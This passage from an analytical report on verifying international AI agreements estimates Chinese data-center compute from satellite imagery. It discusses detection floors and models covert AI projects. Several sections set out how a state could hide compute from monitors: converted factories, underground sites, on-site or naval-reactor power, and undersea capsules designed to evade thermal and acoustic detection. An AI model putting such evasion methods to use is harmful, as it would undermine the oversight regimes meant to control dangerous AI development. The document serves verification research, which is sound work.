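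An official statistic provides a partial check on the estimates for both sites. According to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. If officials counted 8-bit operations, that is about 183,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's combined estimate of 204,000 for Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab. If they counted 16-bit operations, which chips typically perform at half the speed, the total is about 367,000 H100e, more than enough to include both sites. The statistic can't confirm Epoch AI's estimates, but much higher estimates would be hard to reconcile with it.

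Images also helped show that a site was smaller than a company's announcement suggested. In August 2026, the green technology company Envision announced that its newly completed facility in Ulanqab was the world's largest single-site AI computing facility, with room for up to a million AI chips (China Daily, *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Epoch AI lists the site at 118 MW and 48,000 H100e. A million chips sharing 118 MW would get 118 watts each, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI allows per chip at Horinger. Envision was describing what the facility could eventually support, and a rival government that mistook this for current capacity would have badly overestimated China's position.

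The search could have missed large sites because there were many to check. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Most are probably much smaller than Horinger, but a few look big enough to matter.

One is in Datong, in Shanxi province. Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) approves a substation for the second phase of a computing center there. The applicant is called Volcano Cloud, apparently after ByteDance's cloud business. The substation has three 150 megavolt-ampere transformers, one of them in reserve, so it could supply up to about 300 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 210 MW of IT power, nearly as much as Bayin Ulanqab has. All of this equipment is indoors, out of satellites'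 view. The document doesn't establish that the center uses AI chips.

Huawei has another candidate site in Guizhou, in the southwest. AI Magazine (2025) reports that Huawei Cloud has liquid-cooled AI data centers there as well as in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, the province that includes Wuhu. The Gui'an campus in Guizhou has an environmental impact report for its 220 kV substation (Guizhou Water Resources and Hydropower Survey and Design Institute, *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表*, 2025). If a similar document exists for Horinger, analysts could use it to check the 286 MW estimate without relying on the cooling equipment.

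The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has a much larger candidate. According to Tom's Hardware, it has powered up a 1 GW data center built entirely on Chinese chips. If the full gigawatt were in use and the site resembled Horinger, it would have about 340,000 H100e, more than four times Horinger's total. The gigawatt may be a planned size, as with Envision's million chips, but even a third of that would rival the largest site Cottier and Bye found.

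Searching for the sites with the most cooling could also miss one with better chips. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese plans for 39 data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, including one site with 80,500. That site would match Horinger's compute with only about 100 MW of IT power. The plans don't show that the buyers obtained the chips.

The press sometimes reports a site long before it has any cooling equipment to count. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cited people familiar with the AI developer DeepSeek's plans. If each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Ascend 950 generation, the cluster would have roughly as much compute as Horinger has now.

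### A campus in plain sight

Huawei sells cloud services and wants to show that its chips can replace Nvidia's, so it had good reason to publicize Horinger. Outsiders learned where to look from the ceremony. Huawei's documents described the servers, a local announcement gave the status of Building 2, and the cooling equipment stood on the roofs.

A secret project could avoid all of this publicity. Outsiders who found such a site with the same rooftop cooling could still estimate its power and see its fans turning. But if they didn't know the owner, they would have little basis for assuming a chip type, and at 170 MW the estimate ranges from 32,000 to 210,000 H100e depending on that assumption alone. A builder who expected satellite surveillance might also avoid putting the cooling on the roof.

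Outsiders never had to search for Horinger, so the case doesn't show how often they would find a hidden site. It also has no confirmed chip count to compare with the estimate, unlike the first cluster at Colossus 2. To measure how often a search fails, someone would need a list of real data centers that the searchers hadn't seen.

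## Tests of what can be found and what can be hidden

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether a classifier program could recognize data centers that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use his results to estimate the detection floor, the size below which a method no longer finds AI data centers reliably. For satellite images, they put it at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e.

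### Clymer's classifier

The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the test, so it is hard to know how much the perfect score proves. If there were 10, a classifier that misses a quarter of all large sites would still find all 10 about 6% of the time. If there were 100, a perfect score would be about that likely for a classifier that misses only 3%. The result for small sites is also uncertain, because a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's size limit could be anywhere in that range.

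In an earlier attempt, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers on much coarser images from the Landsat satellites, whose ordinary color pixels are 30 m wide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect 10,000 H100e to fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A building that size would cover only about two of those pixels.

Recognizing a data center is easier than finding one. Epoch AI usually knows roughly where to look. After its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they quickly spotted the buildings in images of the area, because they already knew what Amazon's look like. Owners of American data centers mostly aren't hiding them, but Epoch AI told 404 Media that some will be too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount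 of compute.

### Why most alarms would be false

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often Clymer's classifier mislabeled other buildings as data centers. This false alarm rate matters a great deal in a search of a whole country, because almost none of the buildings the classifier checks will be data centers.

Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial and commercial buildings, and 10 of them contain undeclared AI data centers. Suppose also that a classifier finds all 10. The share of its alarms that are real is then:

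Real share = sites found / (sites found + other buildings × false alarm rate)

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

Even if a classifier were right about 99% of ordinary buildings, 99 of every 100 buildings it flagged would be false alarms. It would still be useful because it would cut the search from 100,000 buildings to about 1,010. A government could easily afford sharp satellite images of those buildings, which would cost about $3 million at $3,000 each. But no government could demand 1,010 inspections based on the classifier's alarms.

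Analysts could check the alarms against a second clue, such as a large substation. If this removed 95% of the false alarms and kept every real site, about 60 buildings would remain, and one in six would be an AI data center. It would probably remove fewer false alarms than that, because a factory with big cooling towers is also likely to have a big substation.

People who map other kinds of infrastructure have run into the same problem. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) describes a worldwide search for solar farms and wind turbines, which are much more distinctive from above than data centers. The researchers still had to build a separate model to filter out false positives, and they note that this filtering usually takes a lot of labor.

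Even a perfect data center detector would flag many buildings without AI chips. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. This was probably an undercount, and most of them ran ordinary computing. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a model that uses public disclosures about data centers' infrastructure to identify the AI-oriented ones. Its developers treat it as a screen for likely candidates, not a definite classifier. It would help little with a secret site, because the owner would disclose nothing.

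### Where the 10 MW floor comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten support Clymer's result with an argument about cooling equipment. They assume that each H100e needs about 1 kW, so a site's size in H100e determines how much heat it has to remove.

| Size | Continuous power | Visible cooling | Where similar cooling is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Large banks of cooling towers or chillers | Power plants, heavy industry, other large data centers |
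| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger commercial buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e | About 100 kW | A few ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial area |

At the ratio seen at Colossus 2 (121 chillers for 200 MW), the largest site in the table would need about 60 chillers, the next about six, and the 1,000 H100e site one.

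The argument for a floor near 10,000 H100e depends on the cooling equipment looking too large for the building. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters would therefore look odd. A 1,000 H100e site would not stand out in this way, because a chiller on a mid-sized building is unremarkable. A 100 H100e site fits in a 12-meter container and uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

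This argument is reasonable for a builder who wants to save money. But a 10 MW site can do without cooling towers, as the much larger Colossus 2 does, and it can be in a larger building.

Electricity use is a weaker clue at every size. AI data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A steady 10 MW would stand out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW. At 1 MW, the possible sources include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and at 100 kW there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone. A foreign government would also need the utility's help, or spies, to see the records.

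A site near the floor can still be conspicuous while it is growing. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists one such site at 20,000 H100e and 16 MW of IT power. Its satellite images show three finished buildings with cooling equipment, a fourth whose unfinished roof already holds 17 cooling units, and the foundation of a fifth. Some of this equipment was probably for later expansion, so a site meant to stay at 16 MW would have been less obvious.

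The detection floor is more stable in megawatts than in H100 equivalents (H100e), because compute per watt varies between chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, 10 MW of IT power supports about 4,800 H100e at Horinger and 11,800 at Colossus 2, and would support about 51,000 at Google's 2028 building in Omaha. If satellites can't find sites below 10 MW, the amount of compute that an undetected site can hold will grow with each generation of chips.

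Whether this floor is low enough depends on what an agreement bans. At 35% utilization, 10,000 H100e can perform about 6e23 FLOP a day. The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. A site just below the floor could exceed the strictest limit in less than two days, but would need about four and a half years to exceed the loosest.

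Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 H100e figure comes from one analysis. One analysis can show that sites of that size are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. More effort might reveal them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

The figure is also based on the assumption that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if sites were deliberately concealed, outsiders could not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect those near the upper end to be difficult to hide. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain.

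### Existing industrial buildings

Wasil and colleagues list several ways a state might evade remote monitoring, such as building underground, hiding the cooling or putting a data center inside a power plant. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) argue that using an ordinary industrial building may be easier than using an underground or underwater site. Equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments, nobody would be surprised to see workers coming and going, and there would be little new construction to photograph.

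Deliveries to a small data center would be easier to disguise than deliveries to a large one. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, a site of 10,000 H100e needs about 4,000 chips, or 56 of the racks that Nvidia sells. Those racks would arrive in a few truckloads, and a factory might receive dozens of trucks a day. A site ten times larger would need about 560 racks, plus the cooling and electrical equipment, and those deliveries would be harder to pass off as normal business.

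The power and cooling equipment for a 10 MW data center looks odd on a small building, but an old factory may already have a substation, heavy power lines and cooling towers. Almost half of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so the equipment would not stand out there. An analyst could instead look for changes in the factory's operations. If a steelworks kept drawing as much power but received less ore and shipped less steel, something else would be using the electricity. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to judge whether the growth figures were exaggerated. Nobody has published a similar test on a single factory, where ordinary changes in production could easily hide a 10 MW load.

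Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Some H100 servers use air cooling, so the building might not need liquid-cooling equipment. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centers, particularly because decentralized training could combine several small sites into one large project. Their conclusion is consistent with the 10 MW floor, but it is based on judgment rather than an actual search.

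Workers may reveal a site that looks normal from above. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a secret network with tens of thousands of small sites could not keep all its technicians quiet. MIRI supports an international halt to advanced AI development. The argument is convincing for a network of that size, but much less so for one building with a small, carefully chosen crew.

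Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers. In one American case they cite, three people shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. Workers at a secret military site would face much greater danger. Wasil and colleagues recognize that a state might also stop these workers from contacting anyone. They propose regular interviews with employees as a partial remedy, but the interviews would require the state's permission.

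### Underground sites

A data center in a mine or tunnel would have no visible roof or cooling towers, but the builder would have to remove rock, bring in power and get rid of the heat. Satellite images can reveal the digging. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a monitoring group that used commercial images to identify new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But analysts have watched Lop Nur for decades. If a state dug under a hill that analysts weren't already watching, or used an existing mine, the trucks and piles of rock could look like ordinary mining, a disguise Teague and colleagues expect a state to use.

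The heat is harder to explain away. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, which must leave through air or water. If water carries it away and warms by 10 °C, the flow is:

Flow = heat released / (4.18 million joules per cubic meter per °C × 10 °C)

A 100 MW site would need about 2.4 cubic meters of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes. A 10 MW site would need a tenth as much. The site would have to discharge the warm water somewhere, or else use cooling towers or large vents at the surface.

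Ordinary images can sometimes show warm exhaust, as they did at Horinger and in Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster*. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared cameras especially promising for concealed sites because heat is hard to mask. SatVu (2025) published an infrared image of a Texas bitcoin mine that shows cooling systems and substations, but SatVu chose a well-known site above ground. An infrared search of a country would also pick up smelters and power plants.

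Sensors on the ground could pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, even those deep in a tunnel. The sensors have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching for sites. A builder might also mount the machines on materials that absorb vibration.

### On-site power

Behind-the-meter power, which is generated on site, would keep a hidden data center out of the grid's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be fairly straightforward at any size, and companies that build their own power plants for commercial reasons are making on-site power look normal.

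The plant would need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries, though. A 100 MW gas plant that is 35% efficient burns about 23,000 dekatherms a day, roughly 6% of what the planned pipeline in New Mexico would carry. The exhaust is less reliable evidence, because NASA's TEMPO instrument would probably miss a plant with proper emission controls.

A data center built inside an existing power plant would not need a new fuel supply or transmission line, and its cooling towers and hot exhaust would look normal there. An observer could compare the plant's fuel use with the electricity it sends to the grid, but the difference might be small. A 100 MW data center would use 5% of a 2 GW plant's output, and the operator could attribute the shortfall to maintenance or old equipment.

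Nuclear power would eliminate almost all fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a set of hidden clusters, though not easily. A reactor diverted from a submarine would have few outward signs, but the state would have to give up the submarine.

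### Underwater sites

In the most detailed public study of one hiding place, Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a leading AI model on the seabed with 100,000 H100e, and whether anyone would notice. They relied on calculations and existing projects, since nobody has built anything close to that size underwater.

In the best-documented project, Natick, Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs a commercial site off Hainan, with about 400 servers in each capsule.

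Teague and colleagues estimate that an undersea data center with 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW. Neither power nor cooling is a serious obstacle, because undersea cables already carry several times that much power and the ocean provides the cooling. The site would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed if each capsule held 2 MW, which is more than anyone is known to have achieved.

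Maintenance would be much harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Even if the sealed capsules cut that to an eighth, as with Natick's servers, about six a day would remain. Dry nitrogen wouldn't help much with faults in the optical connections between machines, which technicians often fix by unplugging the connections or cleaning off dust. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this to be expensive and to delay the project.

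Once the site was running, satellites would probably not see its heat. Teague and colleagues estimate how much it would warm the water flowing past:

Warming = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × site width × depth of mixing)

If a site 100 m wide releases 200 MW of heat into the sea and the heat mixes through 10 m of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would be enough to keep the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within the natural variation of the sea's surface temperature. Coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, 150 MW could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a sheltered bay or lake would be a poor place to hide a data center.

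Researchers have used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km. But a plant of that size, about 5.9 GW, gives off more than 50 times as much heat as the imagined data center, and it releases its warm water at the surface. The calculation may still understate the chance of detection. It compares the warming with ordinary temperature swings, while an analyst could average many images of the same spot, as researchers did to bring out the exhaust of the Colossus 2 gas plant.

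Sound travels better than heat in the sea. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening buoy could detect this hum from about 5 to 20 km. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so a foreign government would probably have to place the buoy inside those waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum, and a single offshore wind turbine may be louder than the whole data center. Confirming what was there would probably require an underwater drone with sonar, which the host state might well detect.

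The capsules would be easiest to detect while they are being built and installed. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make suitable capsules. A hundred steel capsules leaving a known shipyard would be difficult to miss. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can install the necessary power cables. Most broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transmitter.

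A state could avoid this scrutiny by laying the cable before an agreement began, or by presenting the work as a wind farm connection. But repair ships would still have to return to the site, giving observers another chance to notice it. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but much less attractive than underground or industrial ones. This seems right, mainly because a technician can walk into a mine or factory to replace a cable.

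### Construction, operation and a missing trial

The public studies mostly agree that a large site is easier to see during construction than in operation. At Lake Mariner, the fifth building's foundation was visible before any equipment was installed, while at Fairwater and Abilene, outsiders struggled to tell when finished buildings started operating. The difference is greater for underground and underwater sites, where outsiders can see the digging or the ships but not the computers.

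A converted factory is an important exception because it needs little construction. Observers would have to rely on changes in its cooling, power use and deliveries, which are the signs with the least evidence behind them. Watching construction also doesn't help with anything a state finished before monitoring began. FAS treats satellite images as one layer of verification among several, and verifying these sites would depend mostly on the other layers.

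No public trial has tested whether searchers can find a deliberately hidden AI data center. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers try to defeat a monitoring system as an adversary would. The estimates published since then combine one test on sites that were not hidden with calculations and expert judgment.

A trial could use load banks instead of AI chips. These are large electric heaters that data center operators already use to test new cooling systems. A friendly government could put 10 MW of them in a few ordinary factories, run them for several months and ask an outside team to find those factories among thousands of similar buildings. The team would have to find 29 out of 29 to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one site in ten. It would also have to report every false alarm. The published account of Clymer's test omits the number of false alarms.

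## Estimates of how much compute a state could keep secret

Nobody has run a trial of how much compute a state could hide, so analysts estimate it by modeling the attempt. The most detailed public model is in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. The supplement estimates the size of a possible covert project, a secret effort to develop AI in breach of the deal.

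### How to model a covert project

A state can divert chips before an agreement or after it. It is easier beforehand, because no inspectors are counting yet. Afterwards the state would have to take chips out of monitored factories or data centers. MIRI proposes video cameras in chip factories and spot checks that count components at different stages of production, including the defective ones. Most of a hidden stock would therefore probably date from before the deal. A simple model of its size is:

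Hidden compute = world stock × share diverted × share of diverted chips that investigators fail to trace

The second part of the model is how long the secret lasts. Satellite images, staff, suppliers and spies could each expose the project in any given year:

Chance of staying secret for n years = [(1 − images) × (1 − staff) × (1 − suppliers) × (1 − spies)]^n

Suppose images and suppliers each have a 5% chance per year of exposing the project, and staff and spies each have a 10% chance. The project would have a 73% chance of staying secret for one year, 21% for five years and 4% for ten. If all four annual chances were half as large, it would have a 22% chance of staying secret for ten years. The four annual chances are invented, and history is a poor source of real ones because the best-kept secrets are missing from the record.

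The formula also treats the four routes as independent, but they aren't. Analysts can use a worker's tip to decide where to point a satellite, and a state that can silence its staff can probably silence its suppliers too. The chances of detection also depend on how hard intelligence agencies look. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that these agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help.

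### The AI Futures Project's figures

The supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American monitoring are competent. The comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which list questions for further research, give the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents before accounting for detection. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5% of world compute.

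Other accounts of the plan give different numbers. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, as the business consultant Hamamoto describes it in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute has to account for its chips. About 1% of sales still have no known destination, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners retired the chips. Satellite images then reveal data centers that hold half of the missing chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

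| Source of the figure | Share of world compute | H100e | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement, 80% interval | 0.1–1.4% | 280,000–3.9 million | What China could divert |
| Supplement, median | About 0.5% | 1.5 million | What China could divert |
| Hamamoto | 0.5% | 1.4 million | Chips still missing after the satellite search |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | 4.2 million | Chips the governments can't trace |
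| Covert branch of the scenario | 0.25% | About 500,000 | One imagined Chinese project |

In the scenario, 0.001% of world compute is about 2,800 H100e, which implies a world total of 280 million. The table uses that total to convert between percentages and chips, except in the last row, which uses the scenario's total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The median of 1.5 million H100e and the share of 0.5% are therefore the same estimate. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's interval, so it is probably a cautious upper figure. The imagined project is a third of the median, but well within the interval.

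These figures are all for 2029. If Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia is right, the world will have about 43 million H100e at the end of 2026, and 0.5% of that is about 215,000. Today's public records could not support a figure as low as 0.5%, because about 17% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 has no publicly known owner. Plan A instead relies on governments opening the sales records of chipmakers and their customers.

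The satellite search is a weak point. It is supposed to find computing power equivalent to about 1.4 million H100 chips that is missing from the sales records. With the chips expected in 2028, 28 sites of 10 MW each could hold all of it, and each site would be close to the smallest size the search can detect.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the top of the supplement's interval. The smugglers faced much weaker monitoring than Plan A would impose, so the comparison with the model is somewhat unfair. Under a deal, China would have to declare these chips. If it didn't, it would already have a stock of chips that could no longer be traced through American records.

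A small percentage can also be misleading, because it represents more compute as the world's total grows. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034, and 0.001% of that is 600,000, more than the entire covert project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* notes that inspectors would have to account for a growing share of compute to rule out a hidden project of a given size. Monitoring at the chip factories would therefore have to be nearly perfect.

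The AI Futures Project thinks further work could considerably improve the analysis behind its estimate. Its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario.

### Whether a small project could catch up

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare, and that a covert project could not keep up with the rest of the world. Alexander reports that even a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project expects the corresponding progress to take about a year without a deal.

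This difference depends on how much research slows down when compute is scarce. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times less compute, AI would take six times as long to improve itself to superintelligence, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 years, or anywhere from 12 to 64, to make the progress that full compute would allow in one. Nobody has tested the ratio over such a range, and the group says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

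A covert project would not have to discover everything itself, however. Plan A would make almost all AI research public, so that outside experts could check whether companies were developing AI safely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress would leak as a result. It assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a thief can obtain by stealing a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

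Share of progress leaked = 0.5 × share of algorithms and data leaked + 0.5 × share of weights leaked

Making research public would reassure people, but it would also help a cheater. 67% of the algorithms and data and 10% of the weights would leak, so a covert project could use about 38% of all progress. (The essay labels the 67% as the share defended, but its total is correct only if that is the share leaked.) The covert project could use 24% of all progress if only a select group of auditors saw the research, and 7% with the tightest security.

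The essay estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to do so and forces the other parties to respond. It gives a higher chance, about 50%, that the deal breaks down within its first ten years. The 20% is one author's overall judgment, and it accounts for the possibility that neither government attempts a serious covert project. Whether one will is hard to predict, because a government that fears superintelligence has a reason to keep the deal, but also a reason to cheat if it suspects that its rival is cheating.

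Critics of *AI 2040* say its plan relies too much on compute. One commenter expects researchers to publish a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. A hidden cluster far smaller than the AI Futures Project's median estimate would then be dangerous, and its operators would get the algorithm from the research the plan makes public. The commenter would restrict publication and have the United States and China place officials in each other's labs. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it secretly.

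A reader of the research list compared chips with brains to make the worry more concrete. If a human brain performs a quadrillion operations per second, 1.5 million H100e could match more than a million brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as a brain uses neurons. Still, the comparison shows that the hidden stock is small only relative to the rest of the world's chips.

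One reply to this argument, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, is that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare, and that Plan A would not obviously make them more common. The record supports this. But a deal would have to last ten years or more, and there have been too few major changes in AI methods to say confidently how often they will come.

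The two sides also cite different evidence about how much compute algorithmic progress requires. One defender of Plan A says about 90% of this progress depends on large-scale compute. MIRI cites early research that found about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Both claims could be true, because researchers can discover a method on a few chips even if it helps mainly in very large training runs. A covert project would benefit most from methods that also work well at small scale.

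### MIRI's answer to the objection that states would cheat

MIRI has proposed an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and it responds to the objection that countries such as China would cheat. It guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but admits that nobody knows. If MIRI had something like today's world stock in mind, this is 0.02% to 1.2% of the total, which is not far from the AI Futures Project's interval. The similarity of the two estimates is only mildly reassuring, since neither group has measured anything like this in practice.

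MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time because chips burn out and inspectors keep looking, but it knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. If 10% failed each year, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 174,000 in ten years, though better algorithms could easily make up for that loss.

For this reason MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. It says that controls on chips alone would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation. It would place auditors inside AI companies and require monitored training runs above 1e22 FLOP to use only approved methods. A covert team could then invent a new method on a few chips, but could test it on a large scale only on its own hidden cluster. MIRI also guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on advanced AI.

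MIRI acknowledges it does not yet have a good definition of the research it wants to restrict. It also warns that verification would become harder once AI systems could do AI research themselves. This problem is now more pressing because AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Watching 500 people would achieve less if a hidden cluster could run thousands of AI systems capable of doing that research.

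The rest of MIRI's answer is about enforcement. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused them. The threat could deter cheating only if a cheater expected to be caught. It would also be hard to carry out based on an ambiguous satellite image, and the AI Futures Project estimates how much compute China could divert without leaving clearer evidence than that.

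MIRI discusses how international authorities could learn what a covert project could achieve by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a cheater might have. This might create the dangerous AI that the agreement was meant to prevent, and MIRI takes no firm position on the idea.

### What a covert cluster could train

The 19,000 H100e that could complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization are less than twice the detection floor of 10,000 H100e for sites that nobody is trying to hide. At the same utilization, the larger stocks in the AI Futures Project's and MIRI's estimates could do far more:

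| Hidden compute | Time for 1e26 FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 167 days | 5.4e25 |
| 19,000 H100e | 88 days | 1.0e26 |
| 100,000 H100e | 17 days | 5.4e26 |
| 500,000 H100e | 3.3 days | 2.7e27 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1.1 days | 8.1e27 |

The figures in the lower rows are maximums, since they assume that all the hidden chips work as one cluster. In 90 days, the imagined Chinese project in *AI 2040* could perform more than five times the arithmetic used to train Grok 4.

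A training run of 1e26 FLOP is enough to produce a leading model. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A treaty that banned only runs above 1e26 FLOP would have allowed most of that year's Claude models, though outsiders relying on public estimates might have thought otherwise.

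The estimate of 19,000 H100e covers one successful training run, without the experiments and abandoned models that come before it, so it doesn't follow that this much compute is enough to compete with Anthropic. If the final run took a tenth of the total compute, a cluster of that size would need about two and a half years for the whole project. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

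The figure also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A state that wanted thousands of copies working on weapons or AI research would have to keep many chips running after training ended. Finally, Anthropic's figure reflects the company's own methods and data. A less skilled team might use 1e26 FLOP and get a much weaker model.

Theft could reduce the compute a covert project needs. A state that stole a finished model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. It could also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit how much a covert project could gain from this.

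*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that takes 19,000 H100e to train in 90 days would take about 3,100 after one year, 520 after two, and 16 after about four. MIRI's agreement would require registration above 16 H100e.

Those projections extend a trend that an agreement would be meant to break. If progress slowed to a third of its current rate, as in MIRI's guess about the 500 researchers, the fall to 3,100 H100e would take three years instead of one. Small clusters might also gain less than sixfold a year if many improvements help mainly in large runs. But any limit on training compute would still gradually allow more capable models unless the parties kept lowering it.

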